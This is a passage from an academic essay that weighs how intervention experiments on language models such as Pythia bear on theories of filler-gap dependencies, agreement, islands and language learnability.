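| Usage-based grammar | Transfer depends on frequency, function and the particular words | Transfer is complete whatever the words or frequency |
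| Copying or matching of number | Swaps at the subject change the verb, whatever nouns intervene | Swaps at an attractor matter as much as swaps at the subject |

The agreement results fit the last row well, but they fit copying and matching equally well. For filler-gap dependencies, the graded transfer between constructions fits inheritance and usage-based grammar best. The evidence from Pythia-1B for feature passing is mixed. In *who the uncle forged the painting with the help of*, swaps work at *forged*, which is on the path to the gap. They also work at *the*, which is part of the subject and not on the path, although it is the first word of the clause.

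### From transfer to grammar

Boguraev and colleagues present their transfer results as evidence that can move linguistic theory forward. An argument from such results to a theory of human grammar needs three premises:

1. If a direction transfers between two constructions, the model uses one variable for both.
2. This variable is the one that the theory describes.
3. The way a model organises grammar is evidence about how people organise it.

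Partial transfer doesn't settle the first premise. Transfer was much weaker at the filler than at the verb, which is consistent with the model recognising each kind of filler separately and then setting a single variable. But several variables with similar directions would also produce partial transfer. All seven constructions share attention heads, which makes a single variable more likely, though one head can carry several variables.

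Lidz and Howitt raise a different objection in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). They argue that the transfer results, and even the method behind them, depend on how similar the constructions look. Linguists posit a common representation for sentences that look much less alike, such as *Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore* and comparatives like *Engineers need less syntactic bias than humans do*.

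Similar word order is not enough to produce transfer. The agreement control, *The boy that the man liked*, looks much like the filler-gap sentences, but filler-gap directions had little effect on it. Similar word order may still be necessary, because the interventions need matching positions in both sentences. The results therefore support a shared variable for seven constructions with similar word order, but they don't show whether it extends to all the constructions that movement is meant to explain.

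Weak transfer across clauses is a more direct problem for the idea of a single variable. Boguraev and colleagues write that a purely modular account of syntax predicts above-chance transfer in both clauses of a longer sentence. They found this transfer at the start of the first clause and at the last verb, but it dropped in between. The drop around *that* is surprising on a movement account, in which the filler should make an intermediate stop there. But the drop may mean only that the trained direction encodes an immediately upcoming gap.

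### What the label leaves out

FILLER_PRESENT is less detailed than any of the theories. It records that there is a filler, but not whether the filler moved, which phrases lie on its path or what kind of construction it belongs to. Desai and Nair cite Chomsky, Gazdar and several others together for the view that different constructions share an underlying mechanism. Transfer supports what these theories have in common, but gives no reason to prefer one over another.

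The label also comes from the researchers, who choose the sentence pairs. A model could use a slightly different variable, such as "this clause is still missing something", and the experiment would give the same result as long as that variable and the labeled one have the same values on the test sentences.

Futrell and Mahowald give a hypothetical example of a closer match, based on c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree structure. Roughly, a phrase c-commands the phrase next to it in the tree and everything inside that phrase. In their example, researchers find a neuron that is positive for a pair of words exactly when the first c-commands the second. This would be good evidence that c-command is useful for processing English, and that a learner can discover it without much built-in knowledge of language.

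Futrell and Mahowald stress that no real experiment would be this clean, and point out that failing to find c-command would be hard to interpret. The method might have missed it, models might not need it even though people do, or people might not need it either.

The loss of transfer when animacy changes is another problem for the second premise, because under the usual theories replacing *who* with *what* does not change the structure. Usage-based theories predict this loss. The usual theories can accommodate it if the model stores the filler's presence together with its identity, since the model needs the identity anyway to predict a suitable verb.

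Researchers could separate the presence of a filler from its identity by training a second direction on sentence pairs where one has *who*, the other has *what*, and the verbs and answers are the same. If removing this identity direction from the filler direction restored full transfer, the structural variable would be abstract.

### From models to people

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple version of the third premise, suggesting that if language models form abstractions similar to the ones linguists propose, those abstractions may be correct. How much such a match supports a linguistic theory depends on what the language model is supposed to model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) distinguishes linguistic performance (how people use language), competence (the knowledge behind that use) and acquisition. An intervention on a trained model bears most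 directly on competence, because it tests what the model has learned rather than how it learned it.

Futrell and Mahowald defend the premise with the contravariance principle, an idea from vision research. A hard problem with many competing constraints has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should end up alike. For example, neural networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Language is also a hard problem, so Futrell and Mahowald expect some similarity between models and brains.

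Philip Resnik disagrees in another commentary. According to the summary in the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), he considers models good candidates as tools but thinks calling them cognitive models overstates the case. One of his examples is that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that dolphins who studied prey capture would still learn a lot from sharks, including which parts of the dolphins' own method are inessential.

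This answer supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. A shared filler variable in Pythia would show that using a shared variable is one way to process English, but not that people process it that way. That conclusion requires models and people to converge on similar mechanisms, and the evidence from models alone is mixed. Pythia and Gemma both use a small set of heads for all seven filler-gap constructions, but ten copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed relied on different heads for agreement, and to very different degrees. Any convergence is therefore in the broad organisation rather than the details.

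Other critics reject the comparison entirely. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that language models are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald call this argument the String Statistics Strawman. They reply that people also learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that people can represent only sound. The intervention studies support their reply, since a direction that controls agreement across an attractor is not a statistic over adjacent words.

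Futrell and Mahowald go further and regard language models as a proof of concept for gradient, usage-based theories. They mention a study in which BERT represented the subjects of passive verbs as less subject-like than those of active verbs. In their reply, they accept that models might succeed by learning the structures of generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded. They write that this would be a striking victory for that tradition, but that researchers have yet to show it.

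The success of language models is weak evidence for either rule-based or usage-based theories of grammar, because a network that learns from usage can still end up representing an abstract rule. Intervention results are more direct evidence. So far, they suggest that representations are partly shared across words and constructions and partly tied to particular ones.

### Learnability and innate biases

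The debate about innateness concerns how learners arrive at a grammar, whatever form it takes. Wilcox and colleagues set out the classic argument from the poverty of the stimulus roughly as follows:

1. Children learn language either with general-purpose methods or with a strong bias specific to language.
2. The sentences they hear are compatible with infinitely many grammars.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right one.
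4. No general-purpose method favours that grammar over the others.
5. Children therefore have a strong bias specific to language.

Wilcox and colleagues reject the claim that no general-purpose method can learn islands. They tested four neural networks without built-in grammar on seven kinds of island and found a significant island effect in 24 of the 28 tests. One network was trained on only about as much language as an older child has heard. They present these results as a counterargument, not as evidence that children learn the same way. They also allow that innate constraints might still best explain why unrelated languages have the same islands.

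Kobzeva and colleagues tested the claim in two languages. Norwegian speakers accept the counterpart of *the book that I wondered whether he had read*, so a learner has to allow this gap in Norwegian but not in English. They used LSTMs and small transformers trained on 113 million tokens of Norwegian Wikipedia and 90 million of English. The networks captured some differences between the languages, but in other cases they generalised more narrowly than people do or wrongly predicted gaps inside English islands. The researchers conclude that current evidence does not support learning without language-specific biases.

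Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied rarer patterns, including parasitic gaps, where one filler belongs to two gaps, as in *the papers that she filed without reading*. Boguraev and colleagues report that, in this study, models trained on small corpora struggled with these patterns unless the training data included extra examples. If extra examples help, the networks can represent the pattern but don't get enough evidence for it from ordinary text, which is the situation the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument describes.

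Desai and Nair base a similar argument on how slowly filler directions developed in their model. They conclude that learners need explicit biases over a structured set of possible grammars, in addition to statistical learning.

The results show that this model needs more text than a child. The inference that children have a language-specific bias is less secure, because children also have other advantages over the model, such as speech, vision and conversation. Desai and Nair mention this limitation. Lampinen argues in his commentary that more varied experience can improve grammatical generalisation, even when the variety is unrelated to grammar. Researchers could test for a language-specific bias by adding one to the model and checking whether the filler direction emerges earlier than it does with richer input.

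Interventions matter to this debate because a model can behave well even if it has learned each construction separately. Lidz and Howitt point out that human islands hold for questions, clefts, topicalization and comparatives. A model could learn a separate constraint for each, or recognise what the constructions share. Lidz and Howitt note that when Howitt and colleagues trained LSTMs on extra clefts, the networks learned islands for clefts but lost them for sentences like *Syntax is easy to ignore*. A person with a single constraint should not lose islands in one construction when learning them in another.

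The shared directions in Pythia show that a network without built-in grammar can learn a partly shared representation of fillers, but they cannot show that a child could do the same, because Pythia was trained on far more text than a child encounters. *Causal Drawbridges* makes the same caveat about its own models of islands.

Futrell and Mahowald allow for innate biases. In their view, large networks can represent almost any pattern but are biased toward some, and human biases could also be soft preferences, whether or not they are specific to language. Kobzeva and colleagues' results are compatible with this view too, because they show that these particular networks' biases differ from people's, but not that human biases must be strict rules.

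### How systematic a rule has to be

Boguraev and colleagues ask how systematic a causal effect must be to count as a rule. The incomplete transfer in their results could mean that Pythia has learned the human rule but applies it noisily, or that the categories are fuzzy in people as well.

People make errors with grammatical rules. In an experiment that Futrell and Mahowald cite, people were 85% accurate on agreement sentences, while GPT-2 gave the right verb a higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of singular ones. Few linguists would conclude from people's errors that English speakers have no agreement rule, so imperfect accuracy alone doesn't show that a model lacks one.

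Other human judgments are close to categorical. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson report that Icelandic speakers accepted 99% of sentences that correctly used a particular kind of gender agreement and 0.3% of those that didn't. The best language model they tested, from 2024, was 57% accurate, and almost all the others were below chance. The argument that human grammar is graded too is therefore a better defence of models on coordination islands, where ratings vary from phrase to phrase, than on rules like this one.

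Even a strict rule can produce graded judgments if memory limits or plausibility also affect people's responses. *A promise of LLMs*, another commentary, proposes building particular constraints into a model's design or training and measuring their effects separately and together. If a strict island rule combined with a memory limit reproduced the human ratings, fuzzy categories would not be needed to explain them.

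Interventions shouldn't be expected to transfer completely between constructions, since directions lose some of their effect even within one construction when the words change. A fairer test is whether changing the construction reduces the effect more than changing the words. In Boguraev and colleagues' results at the verb, changing the construction reduced the effect very little, while changing the animacy within a familiar construction reduced it by more than a third. By this standard, the filler variable at the verb is quite general across constructions, and its main limitation is that it depends on particular words. Priming experiments could show whether people have the same pattern, by testing how much an earlier sentence helps with a later one when the construction, the animacy or both change.

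### Predictions that no intervention has separated

Movement and feature passing both need information about the filler to reach the gap. With step-by-step movement, this information should matter especially at the start of each clause, whereas with feature passing it should matter equally in every phrase on the path. Irish would be a good language for testing this, because the word that introduces a clause can take a special form in every clause between the filler and the gap. Researchers could compare swaps at these words with swaps in the middle of the same clauses. The trace itself is harder to test, because the experiments on the seven constructions stop before the gap.

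Inheritance accounts and usage-based grammar both predict stronger transfer between similar constructions, but only usage-based grammar gives frequency a role in shaping the grammar. The two accounts are hard to separate in English because the more frequent constructions also share more properties. Training small models on text altered to make topicalization as common as questions would change the constructions' frequencies without changing their grammatical properties.

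Copying and matching may be impossible to separate in models that read from left to right. The subject comes before the verb in the test sentences, so information about number has to pass from the subject to the verb under either theory. In BERT, researchers could mask the subject, change the number of the verb, and see whether the predicted noun changes. But such a change would not favour matching, because BERT is trained to guess masked nouns from the surrounding words, including verbs, however agreement works in the grammar.

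Theories of islands differ on which constructions belong together. Subjacency covers embedded questions and certain noun phrases, but coordination needs a separate constraint. Goldberg's account explains all of them through conflicts between the functions of constructions. The acceptability directions in *Causal Drawbridges* come only from coordinated verb phrases. If simpler cues, such as whether the first verb has an object, were ruled out, testing these directions on *whether* clauses would show if the same variable blocks extraction there.
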